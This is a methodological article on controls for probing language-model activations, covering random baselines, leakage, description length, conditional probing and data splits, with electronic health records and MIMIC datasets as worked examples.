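A random network doesn't erase its input. Different words still produce different activations, so a probe can recognise a word and remember its label. With a stated label, the random copy may therefore score well too, which is a useful warning. If the trained model wins, however, a stated label may still be responsible. A trained model could be better at connecting "infarction" with the circulatory chapter, for instance, without inferring any diagnosis from symptoms. (Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran no such control on their chapter directions.)

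Studies also use "random" to mean different things. Hewitt and Liang's untrained network received word representations from the trained ELMo, so it started with a good deal of learned information. A linear probe on this network reached 96.3% accuracy on the real tags, close to the 96.6% reached by a linear probe on ELMo's second layer.

### Memorisation that hid a real difference

Results like that led some researchers to suspect that probes learn the grammar themselves and reveal little about the model. Ray Choudhury and Kalra traced much of the similarity to the test data. Their 17 datasets cover ten tasks, in which a probe receives the activations for a word or phrase, or a pair of them, but not for the rest of the sentence. It can recognise "Met" as a noun in "The Met is closing soon" only if the activations for "Met" already contain information from the context.

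One study compared the language models BERT and RoBERTa with random-weight copies of each, before and after removing the test items that a lookup table could answer. It used a linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer.

The table gives results for BERT with the hidden-layer probe. The accuracies before filtering were calculated from the published accuracies after filtering and the percentage drops.

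| Task | Items a lookup could answer | Before filtering: trained / random | After filtering: trained / random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97% | 97.1% / 82.9% | 84.3% / 48.8% |
| Names of people, places and organisations (CoNLL-2003) | 87% | 96.9% / 85.0% | 86.6% / 57.3% |
| Type of grammatical link between two words (Penn Treebank) | 62% | 93.1% / 65.1% | 86.9% / 44.1% |
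| Whether two words have a grammatical link (Penn Treebank) | 68% | 90.1% / 82.2% | 86.7% / 80.1% |
| Relation between two nouns (SemEval) | 3% | 65.5% / 26.1% | 65.0% / 26.0% |

On the first two tasks, filtering more than doubled BERT's lead over its random copy. Leakage can therefore mask part of a real effect as well as produce a false one.

After filtering, the trained models beat their random copies on all 17 datasets with the hidden-layer probe, although RoBERTa's lead on a set of difficult pronouns was only 1.3 points. With the linear probe there were two exceptions. BERT's random copy did slightly better on those pronouns, and RoBERTa's did slightly better at detecting grammatical links in the Penn Treebank.

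Unequal class sizes can also hide a difference between the model and its random copies. In a dataset on whether two phrases refer to the same thing, 78% of the test answers were "no", and the linear probes scored higher after filtering. When Ray Choudhury and Kalra balanced the answers, accuracy fell as expected, but it fell further for the random copies than for the model itself.

The size of the widened gap depends on which items the filter removed, and the paper is unclear about this. It describes them as items that appear in the training data with only one label. A second rule, which guesses from the frequencies of an item's training labels, should answer all of those items and more, but on the Penn Treebank tags it answered only 42% of items, against 97% for the filter's rule. The filter may instead have removed every item that had appeared in training with the correct label, even if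 it had also appeared with others. A perfect memoriser would then score zero on the remaining items, and the filter itself would cause some of the random copies' collapse.

That doesn't undermine the trained models' results, since BERT still tagged 84% of the remaining words correctly, which a lookup could not have done. The random copies' lower scores are less informative, because the filter selected the items that memorisation gets wrong. Ray Choudhury and Kalra caution against extending their findings to other datasets and offer no automatic way to remove such biases.

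### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows two random controls, because researchers can randomise either the model or the SAE.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations of Pythia language models of several sizes whose weights had been randomised. In many settings, these SAEs reconstructed the activations about as well as SAEs from the trained models, and their features got similar scores for how well automatic descriptions explained them. A feature that is easy to describe may therefore reflect a pattern in the text that even a random network preserves. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running randomised baselines and measuring how abstract the features are.

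*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept the trained model, froze part of the SAE at random values and trained the rest. When probes used the best five features, these partly random SAEs scored only 3–8% below fully trained ones. A version whose random directions could be adjusted slightly matched or sometimes beat a standard SAE on how well the language model worked with the reconstructed activations.

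A high probing score from an SAE is weak evidence that it found the right features if a partly random SAE scores nearly as well. The trained features in these results may still be meaningful, since a random baseline and a meaningful feature can predict the same label. Randomising the model tests whether its training contributed to the score, and freezing the SAE tests whether learning the features did. In a clinical dataset, neither control rules out a leak, because an SAE with random parts still receives every diagnosis name that reaches the model's activations.

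### Bag-of-words and n-gram baselines

A bag-of-words baseline predicts the labels from word counts, without using the model. An n-gram baseline also counts short sequences of words, such as "will not". If these classifiers match the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the model added anything beyond the counts.

Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, trained logistic regressions to predict the answers to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for language models, covering subjects such as logic, law and moral judgement. Some used single words and word pairs, and another used measures of readability and vocabulary. These classifiers can't reason about the questions, but on several benchmarks they agreed with the answer key well above chance.

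Pacchiardi and colleagues then tested whether language models depended on the same clues as the simple classifier. They divided each benchmark's test questions into those the classifier had answered correctly and those it had not, and compared the language models' accuracy on the two groups. Some models did better on the questions the classifier got right, as they would if they used similar clues. But the pattern was inconsistent, and the researchers call their findings inconclusive. Questions that the classifier can answer from word counts may also be easier for unrelated reasons.

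The same comparison would be useful in a probing study. If a probe does well only on the notes that a bag-of-words classifier gets right, it probably relies on similar information. If it also does well on the other notes, the words alone can't explain its success.

Surface clues can give away the label even when a baseline scores poorly. A bag of words ignores position, so it can't detect that ChatGPT's texts tend to end in a full stop. A high baseline score is also compatible with the model having the concept. Words such as "stent" and "infarction" are good evidence of heart disease, and a model that understood heart disease perfectly might not do better than a baseline that relies on them.

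### Metadata-only baselines

A metadata-only baseline predicts the label using only facts about the record, such as the hospital, ward, date, note length and number of tests. It takes little compute and can reveal coding artefacts that a bag-of-words baseline would miss or mix up with medical content.

In the earlier comparison of children's hospitals in Toronto and Stanford, the hospital alone predicted the thrombocytopenia codes well but predicted the blood results hardly better than guessing. Without the blood tests, researchers could not have ruled out that Stanford's patients were really more ill. A high metadata score shows that a shortcut exists, but researchers need other evidence to decide whether it reflects coding habits or real differences between the patients.

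When the hospital predicts the disease label, researchers can train a second probe to predict the hospital from the activations, to test whether the model could use this shortcut. If that probe succeeds, they should report the disease probe's AUC separately for each hospital. If even a flexible probe fails, the hospital is unlikely to explain the disease probe's result.

This control covers only recorded fields, and most datasets don't record who chose the codes or which software suggested them. The control also can't reveal a habit that every recorder shares, such as leaving out mild cases.

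### Description length

A probe's accuracy does not measure the effort needed to achieve it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure that also accounts for this effort. It is the number of bits that a sender who knows the activations and the labels needs to transmit the labels to a receiver who knows only the activations.

In the version that is easier to use, called online coding, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. For K possible labels, each label in the first block costs log₂ K bits, the price of guessing. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total is

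L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns from few examples produces a short code. Another version, variational coding, counts the bits needed to describe the probe itself.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech test on ELMo with a large probe.

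| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real / random tags | Code length in kilobits: real / random tags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word representations, without context | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

In the first row, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, because each word has only one random tag, so the probe doesn't need context. The code for the random tags was still much longer, since the probe had to learn them word by word. The accuracy ranking of the real and random tasks changed with the size of the probe, but the ranking by code length was the same in all ten settings.

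Code length also separates trained from random models more clearly than accuracy does. In another part-of-speech test, ELMo reached 97.8% accuracy with a code length of 192 kilobits, while a copy with random weights above the word representations reached 95.7% with a code length of 294 kilobits.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that large datasets need this method. They argue that with n examples and a simple probe of p parameters, the length of the code describing the probe is roughly (p/2) log n, whichever model supplied the activations. But the total also includes the code for the labels given the probe, and its length still depends on the activations. The formula may also not apply to Voita and Titov's probes, which had two hidden layers. The filtering results support the doubt better, because they show that a plain probe on cleaner data can also reveal the difference.

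Choosing the shorter code can favour a leaked label, because a probe may need fewer examples to learn from a stated diagnosis than from symptoms. Suppose a sender must transmit 1,024 yes-or-no diagnoses. If the notes name the disease, a probe might learn the rule from 16 examples, sent at one bit each, and then give every correct answer a probability of 0.95, which takes about 0.074 bits per answer. The total is 16 + 1,008 × 0.074, or about 91 bits. If the probe needs 256 examples to recognise the disease from symptoms equally well, the total is about 313 bits.

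### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score from the activations' score doesn't measure what the activations add to the baseline. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out that activations could encode part of speech only where a word's identity leaves it uncertain. On their own, such activations would score worse than word identity, because most words have an unambiguous part of speech, but they would supply exactly the information that word identity lacks.

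Their solution is to give the baseline to both probes. One receives the baseline B together with the activations R, and the other receives B with zeros in place of R. The gain in predicting the label Y is

gain = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, R)

H is the uncertainty that remains about the label. It is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the best probe in a family the researcher chooses, such as all linear probes, gives to the correct answer. The choice of family matters because information can be present in a form that no simple probe can extract, as in an encrypted note.

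In an invented set of 1,000 hospital notes, half have a code for heart failure. To simplify the arithmetic, the bag of words contains only the phrase "heart failure", the activations provide one yes-or-no signal, and the probe can learn a separate probability for each combination of phrase and signal.

| Phrase in the note | Signal from the activations | Coded | Not coded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
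| Yes | Yes | 433 | 47 |
| Yes | No | 17 | 3 |
| No | Yes | 7 | 13 |
| No | No | 43 | 437 |

The signal predicts the code well on its own but adds almost nothing once the phrase is known, because it mostly repeats whether the phrase is there. It is right for 88% of the notes and reduces the uncertainty about the code from 1 bit to 0.529. The phrase alone leaves 0.469 bits, and the phrase and the signal together leave 0.462, so the activations add 0.007 bits.

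Suppose another model's signal appears in only 40 notes, all of them coded notes that describe heart failure without naming it. By itself, this signal is right for only 54% of the notes and supplies 0.04 bits. Added to the phrase, it supplies 0.165 bits, over twenty times as much as the first signal, so ranking the models by accuracy would have picked the wrong one.

Hewitt and colleagues used the method to compare ELMo's first two contextual layers. The first gives slightly better part-of-speech accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but Hewitt and Liang had found the second more selective (31.4 against 26.0) and suggested that the first might do better only because words are easier to identify there. Subtracting the baseline gives 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditioning on the word representations gives 0.22 and 0.20, so the first layer still does slightly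 better. In RoBERTa, most of the part-of-speech information that seemed to fade in the later layers was already available from the words themselves.

For records, B can include the hospital, the date and the length of the note as well as the words. A gain then can't come from any of those clues in a form the baseline probe could use, but it can still come from a clue that B leaves out, such as word order. A gain near zero is also ambiguous, since B may contain so much legitimate evidence that even a model with the right concept adds nothing.

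### Probes that mix two features

None of these controls establishes which property a probe's direction represents. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can use a correlated feature even when the intended one is enough for perfect accuracy. This happens because many classifiers favour a wide margin between the decision boundary and the nearest cases.

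Suppose the activations contain a number d for signs of sepsis and a number c for signs of intensive care:

| Patient | d | c | Has sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild sepsis, in intensive care | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Obvious sepsis, on a general ward | 3 | −1 | Yes |
| Some signs against sepsis, on a general ward | −1 | −1 | No |
| Strong signs against sepsis, in intensive care | −3 | 1 | No |

A probe that uses only d and a probe that uses d + c both classify everyone correctly, but the first has a margin of 1 and the second has a margin of 1.41. Training for the widest margin therefore selects the second probe, which includes intensive care (c), even though all the labels are true.

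Researchers sometimes erase a probe's direction and conclude that the model used the concept if it then gets worse at its task. Here, erasing d + c makes the first and third patients identical, which removes the difference in intensive care between them. The other two keep different values of d, so some information about sepsis remains. A model that used only c, perhaps to predict length of stay, would get worse, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that it used sepsis.

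Kumar and colleagues found this error in practice. They trained classifiers on data in which an unwanted concept never varied, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted concept was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". Repeatedly erasing the concept should have made no difference, but whenever the concept was correlated with the task in the data used for erasing, the classifier ended up guessing at random. Stopping early could also do harm. On synthetic data, a classifier that had ignored the concept began to depend on it after a few rounds of erasing.

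Steering has the same weakness. Adding the d + c direction makes a patient look both more septic and more like an intensive-care patient, so either could have caused a change in the model's answer. Steering also does not correct a confounded label.

Kumar and colleagues suggest scoring a classifier on the minority of cases where the usual correlation fails:

spuriousness = |1 − (its accuracy on those cases) / (a clean classifier's accuracy on them)|

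Researchers can train a clean classifier on cases in which the correlated feature never varies. In the example of the two invented hospitals, the minority cases are the 10 coded patients at B and the 60 uncoded patients at A. A disease probe trained only at A gets 60 of these 70 right. A probe that labels everyone at A as coded and everyone at B as uncoded gets none right and scores 1. The most accurate probe that uses both disease and hospital gets 50 right and scores 0.17. This control works only if someone has identified and recorded the correlated feature.

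### Which control catches which fault

| Fault | Control to use | Warning sign | Controls that can miss it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporal leakage | A baseline that sees only which record entries occur, run with and without the late entries | The score depends on entries from after the moment of prediction | Control tasks, shuffled labels, description length |
| Stated label | A bag-of-words baseline, run with and without label names; conditional probing with the words in B | Words match the probe, or the activations add almost nothing to them | Control tasks, shuffled labels, description length |
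| Overlap | One random label per patient, entity or word; a lookup table | Random labels are predictable on the test data | A full shuffle that gives each case its own label |
| Coding artefact that differs between recorders | A metadata-only baseline; shuffling within each hospital; conditional probing with the hospital in B | The hospital predicts the label, or the probe does as well on the shuffled codes | Control tasks, a full shuffle, a bag of words without the hospital |
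| Coding artefact that all recorders share | A second source for the label, such as blood tests or a fresh reading of the charts | The two sources disagree in a consistent way | All the other controls in this table |
| A probe that learns the task by itself | Control tasks, models with random weights, description length | High accuracy on random labels or random models, or a long code | Metadata-only baselines |
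| A feature chosen and scored on the same cases | A full shuffle, with the choice repeated each time | An AUC well above 0.5 on shuffled labels | Bag-of-words and metadata-only baselines |
| A direction that mixes two concepts | Accuracy on cases where the two disagree | Much lower accuracy there than a clean probe achieves | Erasing the direction, steering |

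## Held-out data and what each way of splitting tests

Researchers usually make a test set by setting aside some of the records they already have. If a hospital's notes contain the diagnosis, so do the notes in the test set, and if its coders often leave out hypertension, it will often be missing from both the training and test records. A good score on such a test set rules out little besides overfitting, in which a probe learns chance patterns in its training examples that don't recur.

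A test set that differs from the training data in a known way can expose a fault only if the fault also differs between the two.

| What is new in the test data | Fault this can expose | Fault this leaves in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The examples | Overfitting | All the others, including overlap between patients |
| The patients or entities | Overlap | Stated labels, temporal leakage, coding artefacts |
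| The period | Coding habits that changed | Leaks and habits that lasted |
| The hospital | Local coding habits | Leaks and habits that hospitals share |
| The code version | Dependence on one version's categories | Diagnoses named in the text, or never coded under either version |
| The type of text | Dependence on headings, abbreviations or style | Disease names, which occur in every type of text |

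### New patients

A random split by example can put one patient's stays in both the training and the held-out data. How much this distorts the results varies by dataset. Liu and colleagues split their data by admission, then repeated the MIMIC-III test with each patient's admissions kept together, and accuracy on their relaxed measure fell only from 88.84% to 87.85%. Memorisation did far more harm in the grammar datasets that Ray Choudhury and Kalra examined. Splitting by patient is worthwhile because it takes almost no extra work and nobody knows in advance which kind of dataset they have. Yeo and colleagues split both versions of MIMIC this way.

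Overlap is harder to spot between two datasets. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same hospital and share patients from 2008 to 2012, but those patients have new identifiers in MIMIC-IV. A team that trains on one and tests on all of the other will test partly on its training patients. *ICare-DT* (2026), a study of models that forecast how intensive-care patients' conditions change, avoids this by using a part of MIMIC-III with 23,692 patients who don't appear in MIMIC-IV.

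The language model's own training data may also include the notes, and no way of splitting the probe's data can remove that overlap. Liu and colleagues point out that one of their models, MedFound, was trained on a collection that includes MIMIC-III discharge notes.

In datasets of facts about the world, researchers can split by entity, as they would by patient in medical data, or hold out whole groups of related entities, as Gurnee and Tegmark did with countries.

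### New periods and new hospitals

*AI Gone Astray* (2022) used the first 24 hours of intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV to predict which stays would last at least three days. A neural network's score fell from 0.661 for 2008–2010 to 0.564 for 2017–2019, and a logistic regression's fell from 0.620 to 0.549. Something the models relied on had changed, but the fall alone doesn't show whether it was the patients, the treatments or the way staff recorded them. A split by date also misses any leak that occurs every year, so it did not expose the late diagnosis codes in the study by Ramadan and colleagues.

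Researchers who split data by hospital must decide where to put patients who attended more than one. *Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure* (2025) assigned each patient to the hospital that first diagnosed the heart failure, then trained on four hospitals and tested on two others.

Testing on data from other hospitals won't reveal a leak that is present at every hospital. When Sainsbury and colleagues used complete histories, their sparse autoencoder (SAE) features predicted death almost perfectly on both MIMIC-IV and the multi-hospital eICU data. They had trained new SAEs and probes on the eICU data, so the probes could have learned those hospitals' habits. To test whether a probe depends on local habits, researchers have to apply it unchanged to data from other hospitals.

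### New types of text

Switching datasets usually changes several things at once. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) separated these changes. They paired each of 500 questions from MedQA, a collection of American medical exam questions, with its correct answer and with a wrong one. A language model rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's shorthand and internet slang. They then trained linear probes on four models to tell correct answers from wrong ones in the textbook style.

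| Change from training to test | Average fall in AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Exam collection: MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Exam collection: MedMCQA | 0.21 |

The probes started with an AUC of 0.775 but were close to guessing on MedMCQA, an Indian exam collection. Question format was not the reason. When Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions in the MedQA format and left the answers unchanged, the AUC was 0.559, compared with 0.561 for the originals. By elimination, they suspect the cause is how each exam's writers construct wrong answers. If so, the probes had partly learned the habits of MedQA's writers, much as a probe trained on diagnosis codes can learn the habits of the coders.

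These are exam questions, not hospital records. The closest result for records comes from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who tested their directions on patient questions and found that the directions kept only part of their separability.

### Choosing a feature or layer needs its own data

Picking the best of an SAE's thousands of features, or of a language model's dozens of layers, and scoring it on the same cases rewards luck, as the earlier example of shuffled labels showed. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with a diagnosis. With n₁ patients who have the code and n₀ who don't, its AUC will vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

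√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀))

With 20 patients who have the code and 20 who don't, the AUC of a useless feature has a standard deviation of 0.092. The best of 10,000 such features will typically have an AUC of about 0.84, or 3.7 standard deviations above 0.5. The table assumes that the features vary independently and have no tied values.

| Useless features to choose from | Best AUC, 20 patients in each group | Best AUC, 200 patients in each group |
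| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 0.84 | 0.61 |

The chosen feature's AUC would be about 0.50 on new patients. Researchers therefore need three sets of data: one to train the probe, one to choose the feature or layer, and one to measure the result. The overestimate shrinks as the sample grows. Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose among 65,536 features in one model, but they had thousands of notes, and the AUC was 0.886 on the half they used for choosing and 0.881 on the other half.

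Mishra and colleagues used the test questions to pick the best layer for each writing style, but for the other exam collections they kept the layer that had worked best on MedQA. This probably made the results for style look better. When they tried other rules for choosing the layer, changing the style caused falls of between 0.080 and 0.160. The fall on MedMCQA is larger than any of these, but the fall of 0.12 on MMLU-medical is within their range, so it's unclear whether switching to MMLU-medical causes a larger fall than changing the style.

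A test set also becomes a weaker test if researchers keep looking at it and adjusting their methods. *ICare-DT* discloses that its researchers had read the MIMIC-III test data in 21 earlier rounds of experiments, a count that few papers give. They based none of their main results on MIMIC-III.

### From MIMIC-III to MIMIC-IV

*Data Drift in Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes* (Grundmann, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2024) trained models on MIMIC-III and tested them on MIMIC-IV, where the documentation, the codes and the mix of patients had all changed. The training notes came from *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration*, which kept only the sections of discharge summaries with information clinicians would have at admission and split the resulting 48,745 notes by patient.

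MIMIC-III replaces names and dates with invented ones, while MIMIC-IV replaces them with three underscores. The newer notes often lack a social history. Intensive-care stays in the new data have an average of 15.9 diagnosis codes, compared with 11.3 in the old test set.

Grundmann and colleagues had to find the MIMIC-III stays inside MIMIC-IV to keep the old test patients separate from the new ones. They matched stays on diagnoses, procedures, length and time of day rather than date, because MIMIC-IV alters the dates but not the hours. This let them test the models on many of the same notes under the new anonymisation.

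The table gives AUCs for two of their three models. CORe is a medical language model. ProtoPatient compares each note with learned examples of a diagnosis and highlights the passages that match, which makes its predictions easier to interpret.

| Test notes | ProtoPatient: diagnoses | CORe: diagnoses | CORe: procedures | CORe: length of stay | CORe: death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-III test set | 0.861 | 0.831 | 0.877 | 0.721 | 0.831 |
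| Notes from that set found in MIMIC-IV | 0.794 | 0.811 | 0.888 | 0.717 | 0.828 |
| New intensive-care notes | 0.762 | 0.793 | 0.876 | 0.697 | 0.828 |
| Notes from outside intensive care | 0.763 | 0.794 | 0.854 | 0.596 | 0.848 |

CORe lost little on diagnoses and procedures. ProtoPatient lost ten points on diagnoses in the new intensive-care notes, and about two thirds of that loss was already present on the old patients' notes. Grundmann and colleagues blame the new anonymisation and suspect that the model had relied on particular keywords. The evidence is good but not perfect, because the old notes they could find in MIMIC-IV date only from 2008 onwards.

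The switch to ICD-10 seems to have mattered less. Grundmann and colleagues translated ICD-10 codes back into ICD-9 with official conversion tables and kept the first three digits. The new notes include some coded under each version. ProtoPatient's AUC for diagnoses was 0.771 on those with ICD-9 codes and 0.770 on those with ICD-10 codes. For procedures, it fell from 0.896 to 0.859. (The paper's ICD-9 figures for CORe in this comparison are identical to its figures for patients outside intensive care, which is probably a copying error.)

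The test may understate the effect of the switch because it left out the notes where the change of version caused the most trouble. Grundmann and colleagues removed every note with a code that they couldn't translate automatically. One of the most common of these codes was F32.9, unspecified depression, which could become either 296.20 or 311 in ICD-9.

Liu and colleagues used the same two datasets in the other direction, training a probe on MIMIC-IV stays with ICD-10 codes and applying it unchanged to MIMIC-III stays with ICD-9 codes. They tested it on three broad categories that existed in both. Accuracy ranged from 50.1% to 88.7%, depending on whether the input was text, structured data or both. They then trained a small network on MIMIC-III to adjust the activations before they reached the original probe. Accuracy on the combined input was 91.3% when they trained this network on 361 labelled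 examples and 92.5% when they used all the labelled examples.

This suggests that the activations still contained the information but the probe's directions no longer fitted. The comparison is imperfect because the unadjusted probe could choose from more categories, and the added network could have learned coding patterns in the older records.

All of these notes come from one Boston hospital, so neither study can expose a habit that its staff kept throughout.

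### Transfer between hospitals

According to *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026), large models trained on patient records routinely do much worse at other institutions. The recent results below come from prediction models, not probes, but the same changes affect a probe trained on the same records.

*ICare-DT* reports that models trained on eICU predicted death in MIMIC-III with AUCs of 0.762 to 0.808. The average AUC was 0.794 after further training on 1% of the MIMIC-III training data and 0.864 after further training on all of it. *When Validation Fails* (2025) tried to predict blood pressure and kept only measurements that MIMIC-III and eICU define in the same way. The R² still fell from 0.214 on MIMIC-III to −0.115 on eICU, so shared definitions were not enough to make the predictions transfer.

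*Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026) compared models trained on MIMIC-IV with models trained at Emory, in Atlanta, by having both score the same patients hour by hour. For a single patient, the typical correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.54 among MIMIC-IV patients and 0.59 among Emory patients. Models trained at the same institution agreed far better, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.90. Differences between test patients can't explain the disagreement, since both sets of models scored the same patients. The models had learned different things at the two institutions, but that could be because their training patients differed.

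Results from a single outside hospital can also be misleading. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a review, lists a model with an AUC of 0.720 in development, 0.577 in one outside dataset and 0.798 in another. The review says that only one study had better results in outside data than in internal data, but this model is a second exception. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* reports that AUCs often fall by 0.05 to 0.1 in outside data and lists coding standards among the possible causes.

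According to *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, only 27 of 75 studies of intensive-care sepsis models reported results on outside data. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that tools from Epic, a maker of hospital record software, performed worse in independent tests than the company had reported.

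### When the patients are different

A model may perform worse at a new hospital because the patients there are older or sicker, or have forms of the disease that were rare in the training data. A fall in performance therefore doesn't prove that the original labels were faulty.

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, tried to separate these explanations. They predicted death within 30 days of a heart valve replacement at five Dutch hospitals, each time training on four and testing on the fifth. Predictions were worse at the left-out hospital for four of the five. The researchers then gave more weight to patients who resembled those at the training hospitals. The gap shrank or disappeared at three of those four hospitals but remained at the other. Differences between patients probably explain most of the gap at the three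 where it shrank or disappeared.

This method matches patients on what the hospitals recorded, so if the records are faulty, it can treat a difference in recording as a difference between patients. For example, the share of patients in class 3 of a heart-failure scale ranged from 33.5% to 64.6% across the five hospitals. Clinicians assign that class by judgement, and some of the spread may come from differences in how they judge, so matching on age or a blood test is safer.

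The choice of measure can also make a change in patients look like a failure. Outside intensive care, CORe's AUC for death rose slightly, but its precision fell from 37% to 7%, meaning that only 7% of the patients it expected to die did so. Grundmann and colleagues conclude that it fails to generalise. But deaths were much rarer there, at 0.72% of stays instead of 10.4%. On MIMIC-III, the model flagged 46.7% of the patients who died and 9.1% of those who survived. With the same two rates and the lower death rate, precision would be

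(0.0072 × 0.467) / (0.0072 × 0.467 + 0.9928 × 0.091) = 3.6%

The rarity of death is therefore enough to explain the whole fall in precision, and the model did better than this calculation would predict.

### Labels from a different source

A test can avoid the problem of different populations by keeping the patients and inputs the same and changing only the source of the labels. If a probe has learned the coders' habits, its AUC should be higher against their codes than against labels that don't share those habits.

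*CardioMeta* (2026) shows why a comparison of label sources has to keep everything else the same. Its models learned to predict diabetes, hypertension and heart disease from a national health survey that used standardised measurements. They did much worse on MIMIC-IV, where the labels came from hospital documentation. But the hospital patients were also sicker, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the labels.

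Laboratory values are the easiest independent source to use, and Guo et al. used them for seven conditions. A probing study that does the same must remove those values from the input, or the probe can get the label by applying the laboratory's cut-off to them. It must also leave out untested patients, because a missing result does not mean a normal result. Doctors chose which patients to test, so the study's findings may not apply to the rest.

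Most diseases have no single defining test, so someone has to read the charts, which is slow, as the German sepsis study found. A probing study can use a sample of charts, provided that it includes patients without the code. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 notes have a code, and experts review 200 notes with it and 200 without. They find the disease in 180 of the coded notes and 10 of the uncoded ones. Each uncoded note in the sample represents 45 uncoded notes in the dataset, so the estimated totals are 900 coded cases and 450 uncoded ones, and 67% of cases have the code. Using the sample counts without this weighting would give 180 of 190, or 95%, which is far too high. The 67% estimate is itself rough, since sampling error in the 10 uncoded cases alone could put the true figure between about 53% and 79%.

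The reviewers should read the whole chart without seeing the codes or the probe's scores. If they read only a discharge summary that says "sepsis", their labels may reflect the same doctor's wording.

Experts also disagree, as the MDACE coders often did before they discussed their differences. Disputed cases are often the hardest ones, so dropping them makes the test easier. Two experts can label each note separately, and the study can report the AUC against each expert and on the notes where they agree. If the probe agrees with one expert about as often as the other expert does, a higher score against that expert would mean little.

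Testing a probe against perfect labels can fail to reveal a shortcut. In the example of the two invented hospitals, the probe that used both the disease and the hospital has an AUC of 1 against the true disease.

Matched pairs can expose a probe that relies on which hospital a note came from. A researcher takes one note and changes only the finding of interest, for example from a chest X-ray that shows pneumonia to a clear one, then checks which version the probe scores higher. A probe that uses only the hospital gives both versions the same score. In a second set of pairs, the researcher changes only the hospital's headings and abbreviations, and any change in the score shows that the probe is using a shortcut.

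The pairs must be believable. A note with a clear X-ray and five days of antibiotics for pneumonia contradicts itself, so the researcher may have to edit the treatment too, and the probe could then respond to the changed treatment. If a language model does the editing, its style may become a clue. Mishra and colleagues checked for this by having a second language model rewrite their questions, and the average fall for writing style was 0.079 instead of 0.095.

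### An order of work for building a dataset

1. Fix the claim. Write down the concept, the moment at which the model is supposed to have the information, and whether the study is about what is decodable, represented or used. "The activations after 24 hours represent sepsis" needs different data from "the activations separate finished notes by billing code".

2. Date every field by when it became available to staff. Remove fields that have no reliable time, or limit the claim to finished records.

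3. Split the data into training, selection and test sets before looking at any features. Keep each patient in one set, and check for patients shared with other datasets or with the language model's training data. If the claim is meant to hold beyond one hospital or period, hold out a whole hospital or period as well. Make sure the test set has enough positive cases to give a useful margin of error.

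4. Mask the label names in all three sets, and keep the original versions so that you can measure what the masking changed.

5. Run the baselines on the training and selection sets: word counts, facts about the record such as hospital and length, and a copy of the model with random weights. If word counts already do as well as the probe, change the task or the claim now, before anyone has used the test set.

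6. Relabel a sample of the test set from a different source, including cases without the code. Build matched pairs if the claim is that the model responds to one particular finding.

7. Open the test set once and report the AUC against the original labels and the new ones, with margins of error and separate results for each hospital and code version. List the records you excluded and why. If you had to open the test set more than once, say how often.
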